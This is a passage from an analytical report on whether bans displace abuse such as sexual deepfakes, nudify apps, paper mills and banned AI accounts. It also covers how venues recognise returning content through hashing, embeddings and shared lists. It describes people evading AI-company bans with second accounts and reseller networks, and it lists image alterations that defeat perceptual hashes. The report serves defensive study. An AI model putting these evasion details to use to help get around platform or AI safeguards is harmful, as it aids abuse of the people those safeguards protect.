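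Communities and influencers usually lose much of their audience after a ban, so a ban does more than move the problem. But the people who remain tend to be the most committed and may post more aggressively. If the worst harassers on Kiwi Farms are among the half of its core members who stayed, their targets may notice little benefit from the loss of casual readers.

### How far this applies to AI

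These studies cover people who want others to read what they write, and most of the bans happened before generative AI was widely used. A forum becomes less useful to its members when half of them leave, but an image generator works as well for one user as for a million. AI tools will therefore probably survive a move better than communities do, provided people can still find them.

Some AI misuse depends on an audience. People who share sexual deepfakes on forums want praise, requests or customers, and the services that generate the images need paying users. In these cases, the older studies are still a reasonable guide to how many casual users will drop out. They are a poor guide to what someone who wants one image of a classmate will do, because that person needs to find only one service that works.

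### Models removed from Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share AI models. In May 2025 it banned models that imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 such models among the site's 221,304 items before the ban, or about 15%. Most of these models were small add-on files that teach a general image generator one person's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), 97 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted identifiable women.

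Civitai gave uploaders some notice, and users began copying the models before they disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archiving effort that hundreds of people joined on the chat service Discord. They had software for uploading models in batches to Hugging Face, a much larger, general repository of AI models. More than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared there, under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". On a separate website, anyone could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get a link to the new copy.

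Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the archive held about a tenth of them when 404 Media looked. That is a minimum for the share that survives, since volunteers were still adding models and other copies may exist on private computers. If the volunteers started with the most popular models, the archive could satisfy far more than a tenth of the demand.

The uploaders had disguised the names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not turn up the models. That probably put off casual users, as the Kiwi Farms disruption did, but people who knew about the archive lost very little. The files were apparently unchanged, so Hugging Face could have found them by their hashes if it had used a list of what Civitai had removed.

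Hugging Face could also have looked at the uploaders. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a handful of accounts had posted much of the archive, and that one of them mentioned the project in its profile. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent it links to them, but it did not ban those accounts.

### "Nudify" services that returned

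Nudify services use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Many find customers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and they have a financial reason to come back when Meta, which owns both, removes the advertisements. In *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025), Meta announced that it was suing Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company behind a service called CrushAI, and said that it removes such advertisements when it learns of them and blocks links to the websites. By then, according to The Next Web (2026), Meta had been acting against the advertiser since 2023, and CrushAI had run more than 87,000 advertisements on at least 135 Facebook pages. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had watched CrushAI get past Meta's controls with dozens of web addresses and hundreds of advertiser accounts.

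In an earlier case, Meta removed advertisements for three web addresses used by a nudify site called Crushmate after a researcher reported them. About 230 copies of the same advertisements, which led to a fourth address, were still running when 404 Media published its report. Advertisements supplied about 90% of the site's traffic, so removing all of them at once could have hurt it badly.

Meta attributes these returns to operators who adapt, saying in a statement carried by ABC17 News that some "quickly create new domain names to replace the websites we block". But many operators do not need new domain names. In September 2026, Indicator published an audit of 11,336 advertisements for nudify sites that had appeared on Meta's platforms since February. Of these, 5,909 (52%) promoted web addresses or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company, so displacement is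 a poor description of their return. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the advertisements, many presumably after people had seen them.

Operators with more at stake disguise the whole product. A WIRED investigation, quoted at length in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), found more than 400 connected apps and web addresses that posed as products such as language tutors and workout coaches. Once installed, each app contacted a server that determined whether it showed the harmless version or the deepfake generator. People who arrived through an advertisement on Meta's platforms were more likely to see the generator, while an app store reviewer might see only the harmless version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake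 Tools* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 of them. Meta told WIRED that it had banned the operator in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). If so, the ban did not keep the operator's advertisements off Meta's platforms.

Even a complete advertising ban would not stop some users from reaching AI "nudify" tools. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used such a tool to make at least one image of themselves or somebody else. Chad Steel, who led the survey, says in Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) that many teenagers already know how to reach these services directly or through messaging apps.

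Some services do lose users, however. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked how often people on six Reddit forums mentioned the ten most discussed nudify apps. Mentions of one app dwindled after its terms of service changed in October 2025. The counts do not show whether its users stopped using nudify apps or switched to one of the other nine.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Reddit's ban on its deepfake forum led to the creation of MrDeepfakes, which opened a week later and became the best-known website for sexual deepfakes. Its operators closed it in early May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that they had lost data. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent.

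Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened at three other sites, two of them unnamed and the third 4chan, an anonymous message board. For each deepfake section, they weighted the same site's other pornographic sections so that their combined activity matched the deepfake section's before the House vote. They used this combination to project how many deepfake posts would have appeared without the vote and the closure.

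Activity rose above the projection at all three sites. Over the next 23 weeks, 4chan's request board averaged 3,294 more posts a week than projected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and girlfriends. The deepfake section of the first unnamed site gained 737 posts a week and 111 contributors who had not posted in the previous two months. The second gained 103 posts a week in its AI-generated category, but its categories for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly.

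These increases are too large to have come only from people who used to post on MrDeepfakes. That site had 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 130 posts a week. The first unnamed site gained more than five times that many posts a week. Its 111 extra contributors a week add up to about 2,550 over 23 weeks, though this total may count some people more than once. MrDeepfakes had over 650,000 users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), so some who had only watched may have begun to post elsewhere. Many of the new contributors may have had no connection with MrDeepfakes.

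Better or cheaper image generators could also have increased deepfake posting in 2025 without affecting the other kinds of pornography used for comparison. At the first unnamed site, the rise began in mid-March, well before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules, but acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effects of these events. The study is good evidence that closing the largest dedicated site did not reduce deepfake posting at the other three, but weaker evidence that its users moved to them.

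### Second accounts at AI companies

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (CP24, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who tried to open new accounts, but the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary does not say when the shooter opened that account or how she used it, so whether catching it sooner would have changed anything is unknown.

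The police supplied the missing name, which OpenAI could then compare with its own records. An AI company that bans an account may know only an email address, a payment card and a device, all of which a person can change.

Some businesses routinely replace banned accounts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes services that resell access to its models in countries where it does not offer them. These services spread their customers' requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts, more than 20,000 in one case. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it, so a single ban does little to disrupt the business.

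Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says what fraction of banned users come back, and these two cases are too unusual to base an estimate on. OpenAI's case became public because of a mass killing, and Anthropic's involved organised resellers. Most people who lose an account have far less reason to return. Those who want to continue can switch to a competitor, or download a model and run it on their own computer, where no company can ban them.

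### When displacement is partial and when it is nearly complete

When people use a site for an audience or for each other's company, only some of them are likely to move to a new site after a ban. Casual members drift away if the new site is less convenient, and newcomers are less likely to find it by chance. Displacement is also likely to be partial for a tool whose customers find it mainly through advertisements, as long as the platform removes all the advertisements at once.

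Displacement is also more likely to be partial when the operator depends on a supplier that is hard to replace. Payment processors helped change Civitai's policy after people had used the site for years to make models of real women, and MrDeepfakes closed because it lost one provider. Many nudify services also rely on the same few suppliers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an audit of 85 such sites, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided the sign-in for 53. Cutting off suppliers is less effective against an operator like the owner of Kiwi Farms, who had the skill and determination to keep finding new ones.

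Displacement is likely to be nearly complete when someone still has a working copy of what a venue removed, can easily set up elsewhere and does not need an audience. A model file works the same way on any repository, a reseller with thousands of accounts loses little when one is banned, and paper mills move between journals. In these cases a ban at a single venue achieves least on its own, and the next venue has the most to gain from a warning it can use.

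## Recognising the same content or actor at a second venue

A warning's usefulness depends mostly on whether the next venue can recognise the content or actor described. The strictest test, checking whether two files are identical, almost never produces a false match but misses files with even trivial changes. Looser tests, which look for similarities in appearance, meaning or behaviour, can still find a match after larger changes. However, they flag more innocent material and usually require the first venue to share more confidential data.

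### Identical files

Ordinary hashes, such as the common SHA-256, are called cryptographic hashes, and even a tiny change to a file stops its hash from matching the original's. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are almost certainly identical, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

Matching files by their hashes works well when people copy them unaltered, as with the AI models that volunteers moved from Civitai to Hugging Face under disguised names. It works badly for pictures because many services convert or compress them on upload, which changes the hash even if nobody meant to disguise the picture.

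The first venue discloses very little by sharing a picture's SHA-256 hash. Nobody can reconstruct the picture from the hash, but anyone who already has the picture can compute its hash and check whether it is on the list.

### Pictures that look alike

Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced that the company was releasing PDQ, its perceptual hash for photographs, for anyone to use. The documentation for an independent version, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), lists the steps. The software shrinks the picture, discards the colour and blurs the result into a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and keeps the 256 broadest. Patterns with values above the median for that picture become 1s and the rest become 0s, giving a 256-bit hash.

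To compare two pictures, software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. The documentation quotes Meta's specification, which treats a distance of 31 bits or fewer as a match. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test for the Australian Federal Police, gives the limit as 30. The two limits have the same effect for nearly all pictures. Because the cut-off is the median, half of the bits in each hash are 1s, and two hashes with equal numbers of 1s always differ in an even number of places, so a distance of exactly 31 almost never occurs.

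If two pictures are unrelated, each pair of corresponding bits in their hashes agrees or disagrees like a coin toss. The distance should then average 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs and found an average of 128 and a standard deviation of 8.2. A distance of 31 is about twelve standard deviations below the average. If the bits were coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would match with a probability of about 10^−37. At that probability, a platform that compared a billion uploads a day with a list of ten million hashes would not expect one chance match in the lifetime of the universe.

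Real photographs are less random than coin flips, though, and the closest pair in the Flickr sample differed by only 10 bits. McKeown and Buchanan do not say what those two pictures were, but they had removed only exact duplicates from the collection, so the pair may have been two nearly identical shots. False matches of this kind involve an innocent picture that looks like the banned one. In Ofcom's example, two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

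Hashes can also match unrelated pictures when the pictures are plain. In *MONET* (2026), a project to build a large image collection without duplicates, a 64-bit hash called pHash grouped a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug as near-duplicates, because each was a small object on a uniform background. PDQ's hash is four times as long, and its software also gives each picture a quality score out of 100. Meta recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less, which mostly come from pictures with few features.

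The list can be wrong. If somebody adds an innocent picture by mistake, every copy of it will match perfectly. The second venue may be unable to discover the error, because the hash does not show what the original was or why anyone added it. For child abuse material, it may also be illegal to keep the original for checking.

### What a perceptual hash misses

McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 of the photographs and measured how far each copy had moved from its original:

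| Change | Average PDQ distance (bits out of 256) |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlarging by half | 6 |
| Shrinking to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark in one corner | 26 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 83 |
| Adding a 30-pixel black border | 101 |
| Mirroring | 127 |

The average distance for watermarked copies is within the limit, but the distances vary enough that many of these copies would be missed. A mirrored copy is as far from its original as an unrelated picture is.

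Dalins and colleagues reached similar results with 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations. PDQ matched 99.96% of copies in a new file format but missed just over half of those with a large, opaque logo. Cropping as little as 5% of a picture could take it past the limit for a match. The software can also hash mirrored and quarter-turned versions of a picture, which deals with mirroring but not cropping. Dalins and colleagues estimated that catching cropped copies would require raising the limit to nearly 60 bits, which would produce more false matches.

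Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a trained neural network, is less affected by cropping, which changed 6% of its bits in McKeown and Buchanan's test, compared with 33% of PDQ's. But Ofcom reproduces two unrelated, unaltered pictures that have the same NeuralHash.

Usually, none of these hashes will match a newly generated image of the same scene. If someone asks an image generator twice for the same woman in the same room, the two images will differ in pose, framing and lighting, and so in their pattern of light and dark. None of these tests used AI-generated images, but the result follows from how the hashes work. If AI changes only the face in a photograph, the hash may still match. The Tech Coalition says in its *Annual transparency report 2025* that its members can often identify known abuse material by hashing, but that unseen material is harder to detect, particularly when AI generated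 it.

Video hashes have similar weaknesses. Facebook released one alongside PDQ that combines information from frames across the whole video. In the Australian test it recognised videos at lower quality or half the size, but adding a five-second title screen at the start sharply reduced its success.

*Dataset Collections* (2026) gives a rare count of the duplicate scientific images that a perceptual hash misses. The study searched collections of medical scans for duplicates and checked pairs by hand. Of the pairs the hash had flagged, 99% were duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 pairs it had not flagged. Many of those 974 were different reconstructions of the same scan. Each of the 4,000 pairs matched an image with its closest candidate rather than a random image, so the share of all duplicates that the hash missed is unknown.

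*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that scanned documents are even harder to match. Scanner noise can give two scans of the same page different hashes, and two forms filled in from one template differ in exactly the details that change a hash. The researchers compared the page images and the recognised text instead of hashes. A venue that receives forged letters or invoices could do the same.

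A venue that shares a PDQ hash sends 256 bits and no picture, but sharing hashes still carries a privacy risk. Ofcom describes experiments in which researchers turned perceptual hashes back into rough likenesses of the originals, and warns that a hash of personal data is also personal data. Both venues also have to use the same hash function. Of the 57 companies that answered Tech Coalition's survey, 37 use Microsoft's PhotoDNA, whose hashes cannot be compared with PDQ's. Ofcom knows of no way to convert a list from one function to another, so a venue that switches has to hash the original pictures again, which is possible only if someone has kept them.

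### Text, titles and topics

Plagiarism software counts the passages a manuscript shares with published text, so it catches copying but can miss thorough rewording. It missed all three AI rewrites that Maupin and colleagues tested for their study in *BMC Medicine*.

The researchers found their 411 redundant papers by topic, without comparing the prose. They listed 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, searched the titles of NHANES papers for both, and read the titles and abstracts of those that shared a pairing. The 411 papers covered 156 pairings and made up 12% of the 3,465 papers on the listed topics. There were 12 redundant papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. The three rewritten manuscripts kept their sources' exposures and outcomes, so a search by topic should have found them all.

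Journals could have found some of these duplicates without outside information. On 67 occasions, a journal published a pairing that it had also published in another paper, 29 of them at *Frontiers in Nutrition*. Even a careful literature search would have missed others. For the three pairings that Maupin and colleagues examined closely, authors had often submitted the papers at about the same time, so there was nothing in print to find. Only comparing the manuscripts under review would have revealed these duplicates.

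A match gives an editor reason to ask what the new paper adds, but it does not prove misconduct, because the authors may not have known about the other paper.

To let others search by topic, a publisher has to disclose something about unpublished work. Sharing only the name of the dataset, the exposure and the outcome reveals much less than sharing the title, abstract and author list, but it could still give away a researcher's idea to a competitor.

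### Comparison by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text or picture, so that items with similar meaning or content get similar lists. Software can then compare two items by measuring how close their lists are. A paragraph and its paraphrase may have close embeddings even if they share hardly any phrases.

*MONET* used both methods on pictures. It first removed more than 20 million duplicates with a perceptual hash, then used an embedding to look for mirrored, heavily cropped or colour-shifted copies that the hash could not detect. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reduced an embedding of 768 numbers to a 96-bit string, which venues can store and compare like an ordinary perceptual hash.

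Embeddings are the obvious way to match manuscripts that AI has rewritten, though Maupin and colleagues did not test them. Embeddings are better for choosing which papers somebody should read than for deciding what to reject, because honest papers on the same subject are also close in meaning. The 28 NHANES papers on depression would probably lie near one another, and so would a study and an independent attempt to repeat it. A similarity threshold strict enough to avoid flagging a whole field would miss some of the rewrites.

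The first venue has to send the embedding or let the other venue query it. Since an embedding preserves meaning, both venues should treat it as at least as revealing as a perceptual hash. They must also use the same model, and if they change it, they have to recompute every embedding.

### Behaviour and infrastructure

Someone who makes new content for every attempt may still reuse a payment card, phone number, web server or email provider. A shared server or card can therefore link accounts that have no visible connection, such as those behind deepfake apps disguised as language tutors and workout coaches.

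Matching account details works best against businesses that make many attempts. It will not catch a banned user who opens one new account with a new email address and a different card. It can also implicate innocent people, because families share cards, university staff share internet connections and phone companies give old numbers to new customers. The details are personal data, and more sensitive than an image hash.

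Platforms also want to recognise patterns of behaviour. The *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) from GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorist use of the internet, notes that attempts to get around an AI model's restrictions can look harmless individually. GIFCT wants to trace coordinated campaigns across platforms without identifying individuals. At the end of 2025 this was a medium-term goal that would start with pilot projects.

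Journals have tried simpler clues. Wittau and Seifert (2023), in *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology*, compared 12 papers that the journal had retracted as fakes with 733 others from the same years, checking features that earlier studies had proposed as warning signs. The last column follows from their counts:

| Feature | Fake papers (of 12) | Other papers (of 733) | Share of flagged papers that were fake |
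|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in China | 11 | 133 | 7.6% |
| Only commercial email addresses | 8 | 270 | 2.9% |
| No author with an ORCID identifier | 5 | 277 | 1.8% |

An editor who rejected every paper with only commercial email addresses, such as Gmail, would have turned away 270 apparently honest papers to stop eight fakes. Many of those 270 came from China, Egypt, India, Brazil, Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, where university email can be less reliable. Researchers elsewhere also use commercial addresses because they can keep them when they change jobs. The missing identifiers don't help to pick out the fakes, which lacked them about as often as the other papers did.

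The clearest difference was that the fakes cited an average of 2.6 papers that journals had since retracted, compared with 0.1 for the others. But an editor may have to decide on a paper long before the papers it cites are retracted. Wittau and Seifert conclude that even a combination of country, email address and retracted references would flag too many honest papers. Their sample is small, and as eleven of the fakes appeared within about a year, they may all have come from one mill. Another mill's papers could look different, which is a further reason not to turn these features into a rule.

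### Networks of co-authors

Researchers usually write with supervisors, students and colleagues who also write with one another. People who buy authorship of the same paper rarely publish together again, and Porter and McIntosh use this to detect paper mills.

They use the clustering coefficient, the share of possible pairs among a researcher's co-authors who have written together. Suppose a researcher has written ten papers, each with four new co-authors. Her 40 co-authors could form 780 pairs, but only 60 have written together, so the coefficient is 0.08. If she had written all ten papers with the same four colleagues, it would be 1. A low coefficient is most suspicious in someone who started publishing recently and has already published a lot. Paper mills also need a few authors with a publication record to make a paper look credible, and are likely to overuse those authors.

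Researchers connected to the networks that Porter and McIntosh flagged were also connected to 37% of the papers identified by two other methods. One method searches for "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that paraphrasing software substitutes for technical terms, and the other searches for papers that rest on unreliable references. The overlap between such different methods is encouraging, but the 37% figure does not measure how many of the flagged researchers were innocent.

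Some flagged researchers could certainly be innocent. Statisticians, for example, often work with many unconnected groups, and the measure does not work well in fields like particle physics, where papers have very long author lists. An honest researcher can also end up in a suspicious network because a lead author secretly sold a place on their joint paper. Porter and McIntosh therefore want each case investigated before anyone uses a flag against a researcher.

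The method needs only published author lists, so no journal has to reveal its submissions. But it depends on people having published enough to leave a pattern, and someone who buys a single authorship has not published enough. Journals could examine first-time authors more closely, as Porter and McIntosh suggest, but most of them will be honest people starting their careers.

### Verified identity

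A venue that checks a passport or other official document can recognise a banned person who returns with a new email address. It could also discover that someone listed as an author on a manuscript never agreed to it. An ORCID identifier does not show who a researcher is. Researchers register it themselves to distinguish their work from that of others with the same name.

Document checks are already common on large platforms, mainly to establish age. In the Tech Coalition's survey, 26 companies used them and 20 used facial analysis. But a paper mill's customers can pass these checks with their own passports, the mill's owner need not be named on any paper, and a banned user can ask a friend to pass the check.

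The service that checks passports could give each person a code, and venues could exchange the codes of people they had banned without sending copies of the passports. Exchanging codes would stop returning users more reliably than exchanging email addresses, but it would also make a mistaken ban much harder to escape.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

An AI company can mark content when its model generates it. The mark travels with the file, so venues don't have to send each other anything. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to the file, of which camera or program made it and how people edited it. The main standard is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't include it, and many sites remove it when they process an upload.

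A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself that can survive resizing and compression. Google's SynthID adds one to images made by the company's models. Its version for text slightly shifts the model's choice of words, creating a pattern that software can detect in a long enough passage unless someone rewrites it. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so such marks should become more common.

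A watermark shows a second venue which company's model made a picture, and that company may be able to find the account used. It does not show that the first venue removed the picture or that anyone misused it. A watermark is more informative when someone presents a generated picture as a photograph, such as a microscope image of cells in a manuscript. The lack of a watermark proves nothing, because people can run freely available models that add none, and a nudify service has no reason to label its product.

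Software that estimates whether AI made an unmarked picture is a poor basis for a warning shared between venues. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that these detectors can give very different scores to copies of the same image after resizing and compression. Two venues with the same detector could therefore reach opposite conclusions about one picture. The researchers got better results by combining the scores of several copies and accounting for each copy's quality, but a venue has to find those copies first.

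### Comparing lists without revealing them

Suppose two AI companies want to know which banned customers they have in common, but neither may show its list to the other. Exchanging hashes of the customers' email addresses would not keep the lists private, because either company could hash billions of likely addresses and see which ones match. Hashing phone numbers would not work either, because there are few enough possible numbers to try them all.

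Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share while hiding the rest. In a common version, both companies use the same public rule to turn each address into a number. Each then raises its numbers to a secret power, divides by an agreed large prime, and keeps the remainder. They exchange the results, and each does the same to the other's numbers with its own secret power.

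This example uses numbers far too small to be secure. The prime is 23, and one customer's address becomes 4. Company A's secret power is 3, so it computes 4³ = 64, divides by 23, and sends the remainder, 18, to company B. B's secret power is 5, so it computes 18⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3, and sends that back. The same customer is on B's list, so B also computes 4⁵, which leaves 12, and sends it to A. A computes 12³ and also gets a remainder of 3. The results match because the order of the powers makes no difference, so A knows that this customer is on both lists. An address that became 9 would give 6 instead. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither company can work back from the numbers it receives to the other's addresses.

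A company can still cheat by filling its list with guesses. This would be a danger if publishers used the technique to compare the topics of manuscripts under review. The exposures and outcomes that Maupin and colleagues listed make only 35,154 combinations, and a publisher that entered them all would learn which of them were on its rival's list. Participants therefore need a limit on how many entries each can submit and a way to check that the entries are genuine.

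The basic technique also finds only exact matches. Two spellings of one email address count as different people unless both companies standardise them first, and two perceptual hashes that differ by 2 bits count as different pictures. Versions that tolerate small differences take more computing. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* combines its 96-bit hash with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting them. With this kind of encryption, a venue could send an encrypted hash to the holder of a list and receive an encrypted answer that only the venue could read.

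## What publishers share with each other

Authors submit manuscripts in confidence, so a publisher that wants to warn others about a manuscript has to decide how much to disclose. The most private warning is a message from one editor to another about a single case, and the most public is a retraction notice. Between these two, publishers pool manuscripts still under consideration so that software can compare them.

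### Editors writing to other editors

In March 2015, Yentis, in *Sharing of Information Among Editors-in-Chief Regarding Possible Misconduct*, set out COPE's rules for editors who want to consult each other about a suspicious paper or author. Yentis edited the journal *Anaesthesia*. COPE took up the subject after several prominent cases, including those of the anaesthetists Joachim Boldt and Yoshitaka Fujii, in which editors of different journals worked together and published joint letters. The guidance has seven points:

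1. Editors should share information only when they need to do so to prevent or respond to suspected misconduct.
2. They should ask the author first. They should contact other editors only if the author does not reply or replies inadequately, or if the problem seems to affect more than one journal.
3. They should tell only those editors who may know something relevant, and tell them as little as possible.
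4. They should give facts and leave out inference. COPE recommends adding that the message does not indicate "a judgment of wrongdoing".
5. They should keep the exchange confidential, for example by marking emails as such and asking recipients not to forward them.
6. Every journal should warn authors in advance that it keeps submissions confidential except for peer review and to investigate possible misconduct.
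7. The same rules apply when the suspicious paper is already in print.

The statement required by the fourth point is more than a legal precaution, because another editor's reply may clear the author. The reply may confirm, for instance, that she withdrew the paper from one journal before submitting it to the next.

COPE has not revised these rules. Its web page for the guidance lists only the 2015 version. Later changes, most recently in February 2024, were to things such as the document's design and how to cite it.

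The rules work best for investigating a case that has already spread across journals, like those of Boldt and Fujii that prompted them, but are of little use for warning the next journal. Boldt and Fujii had long lists of publications, so an editor who doubted one of their papers could easily see which other editors to ask. An editor who has just rejected a suspected paper-mill manuscript doesn't know where the mill will send it next. The third point rules out writing to every journal in the field, and the fourth prevents the editor from telling the recipients about the suspicion.

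Editors who receive a message may also ignore it. When the editor of the pharmacology journal reported ten papers to the journals that had published them, only two answered.

### What the STM Integrity Hub receives and returns

STM, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers, runs the Integrity Hub, a shared system that screens manuscripts for signs of fraud. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The New STM Integrity Hub* (2022) describes the prototype, which let a publisher share all or part of a manuscript with screening tools and get the results back. The hub added a pilot check for duplicate submissions in October 2023. IEEE, Sage and Taylor & Francis were among the first publishers to sign up, according to STM.

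Rockefeller University Press's staff guide, *Duplicate Submissions*, explains how this check works. When an author submits a paper, the submission system automatically sends data about it to the Hub. The Hub compares the paper with those that other participating journals are considering. It keeps the data until it receives a signal that the journal has accepted or rejected the paper, or that the author has withdrawn it. If two manuscripts match, the Hub alerts both publishers and shows how closely the abstracts and author lists agree.

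RUP's staff then put the paper on hold, contact the other publisher and share the author list to confirm the match. If the other journal rejected the paper before it arrived at RUP, the alert is a false positive and the paper can go ahead. False positives also occur when a journal rejects a paper but notice of the rejection never reaches the Hub. If both journals are still considering the paper, RUP withdraws it and tells the author why. RUP does this whether it received the paper first or second, so if the other publisher has the same policy, the author loses both submissions.

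RUP's staff can also mark a confirmed duplicate as a suspected paper-mill product. According to RUP, STM sees that mark, but the other publisher sees only that RUP has confirmed the duplicate. Withholding the suspicion from the other publisher follows COPE's advice to share facts and keep inferences private. It also avoids some false accusations, since publishers in an STM survey thought only about half of duplicate submissions came from paper mills, as Cafolla reported. But the other publisher may then treat a mill's manuscript as one author's mistake and not look for more like it.

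The Hub runs other checks, either automatically at submission or when a publisher's staff upload a manuscript that worries them. By June 2026 it included 20 tools, according to STM (2026). STM explains that one of them, Papermill Alarm, rates each paper red for high similarity to known paper-mill content, orange for moderate similarity or green for none. Another tool checks for references to retracted papers.

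Publishers' integrity specialists also contribute to a shared watch list of fake domains and email addresses, according to a 2024 article by van Rossum, the Hub's product director. The list can link manuscripts that have no text or images in common if the sender reused an address or domain. Listing a domain that imitates a university's is fairly safe, because no honest author should have an address there. Individual addresses need more care because mills sometimes register them in the names of real academics, so an address may belong on the list even though the person it names has done nothing wrong. Van Rossum does not describe how publishers check entries or remove mistaken ones. A reader who commented on his article asked that people on any list of offenders be told and be able to object.

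STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) explains that each publisher decides for itself what to do with the Hub's results. The Hub does not reject papers. This arrangement also matters under competition law. At Karger, a health sciences publisher, a central integrity team handles alerts about duplicates, while at RUP they also go to the managing editors.

### Who takes part

Any member of STM may join the Hub. Other publishers can apply to a committee, which checks their standards of publishing and research ethics. All participants must sign a legal agreement and pay a fee based on how many manuscripts they receive. More than 50 publishers had built the Hub into their editorial work by June 2026. That is a small part of an industry with thousands of publishers, as Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) notes.

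The Hub covers a larger share of manuscripts than of publishers, because most of the biggest companies take part. It screens 200,000 papers a month, or 2.4 million a year. That equals 38% of the 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2025, according to STM. But journals reject a large share of submissions, so they must have received many more than 6.3 million, and the Hub probably screens well under 38% of them.

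A duplicate check works only if both journals take part. Suppose a mill picks two journals at random, with busier journals more likely to be picked. If the Hub covers 38% of submissions, it covers both journals only 14% of the time (0.38 × 0.38). Doubling its coverage would raise that to 58%, so existing members benefit substantially when other publishers join. These figures are upper limits, because members choose which checks to use and a mill can avoid sending two copies to publishers it knows are members.

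### From abstracts to full text

In its first year, the duplicate check compared only metadata, such as titles and abstracts. A mill could get around it by rewriting the abstract and changing the authors. Elsevier then donated software to the Hub that compares the full text and is free to all members. According to Cafolla, a few publishers were testing it in August 2024, and STM planned to extend it to the rest that year. STM's January 2026 report lists Elsevier among the publishers that have donated technology, but does not give the number of publishers whose manuscripts are now compared in full.

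Comparing full texts makes evasion harder, since a mill has to disguise the whole paper. But chatbots have made this easier to do, as Maupin and colleagues' test showed. Publishers also have to trust the Hub with entire unpublished manuscripts, when an abstract used to be enough.

### Manuscripts that return after a decision

The duplicate check has another limit, which van Rossum explained in a reply to a reader in 2024. The Hub compares only manuscripts that journals are currently considering and removes each one as soon as a journal decides on it. It therefore can't detect a mill that submits a paper to one journal at a time, whether the mill waits for a rejection or withdraws the paper before trying the next journal.

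This limit probably still applies. RUP's undated guide describes the same procedure and tells staff to let a paper proceed if another journal has already rejected it. In June 2026 STM described cross-publisher pattern recognition as still in development. The 2022 prototype included a check for resubmitted paper-mill material that had been retracted, but van Rossum's 2024 account of the Hub does not mention it. Even if that check is in use, it cannot catch a paper that no journal has published.

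Of the ten suspect papers that left the pharmacology journal and appeared elsewhere, only two had been under consideration at both journals at the same time, so the Hub's check could have caught two at most.

Removing rejected papers protects honest authors, who need to be able to submit elsewhere. But the reader who prompted van Rossum's explanation described a case where they may still get into trouble. A journal reviews a paper harshly and invites a revision. The author gives up on the journal and submits elsewhere, while the editor assumes a revision is coming and keeps the paper on the active list. The second submission then looks like a duplicate. The reader suggested that editors ask authors immediately whether they intend to revise, and remove the paper if they do not.

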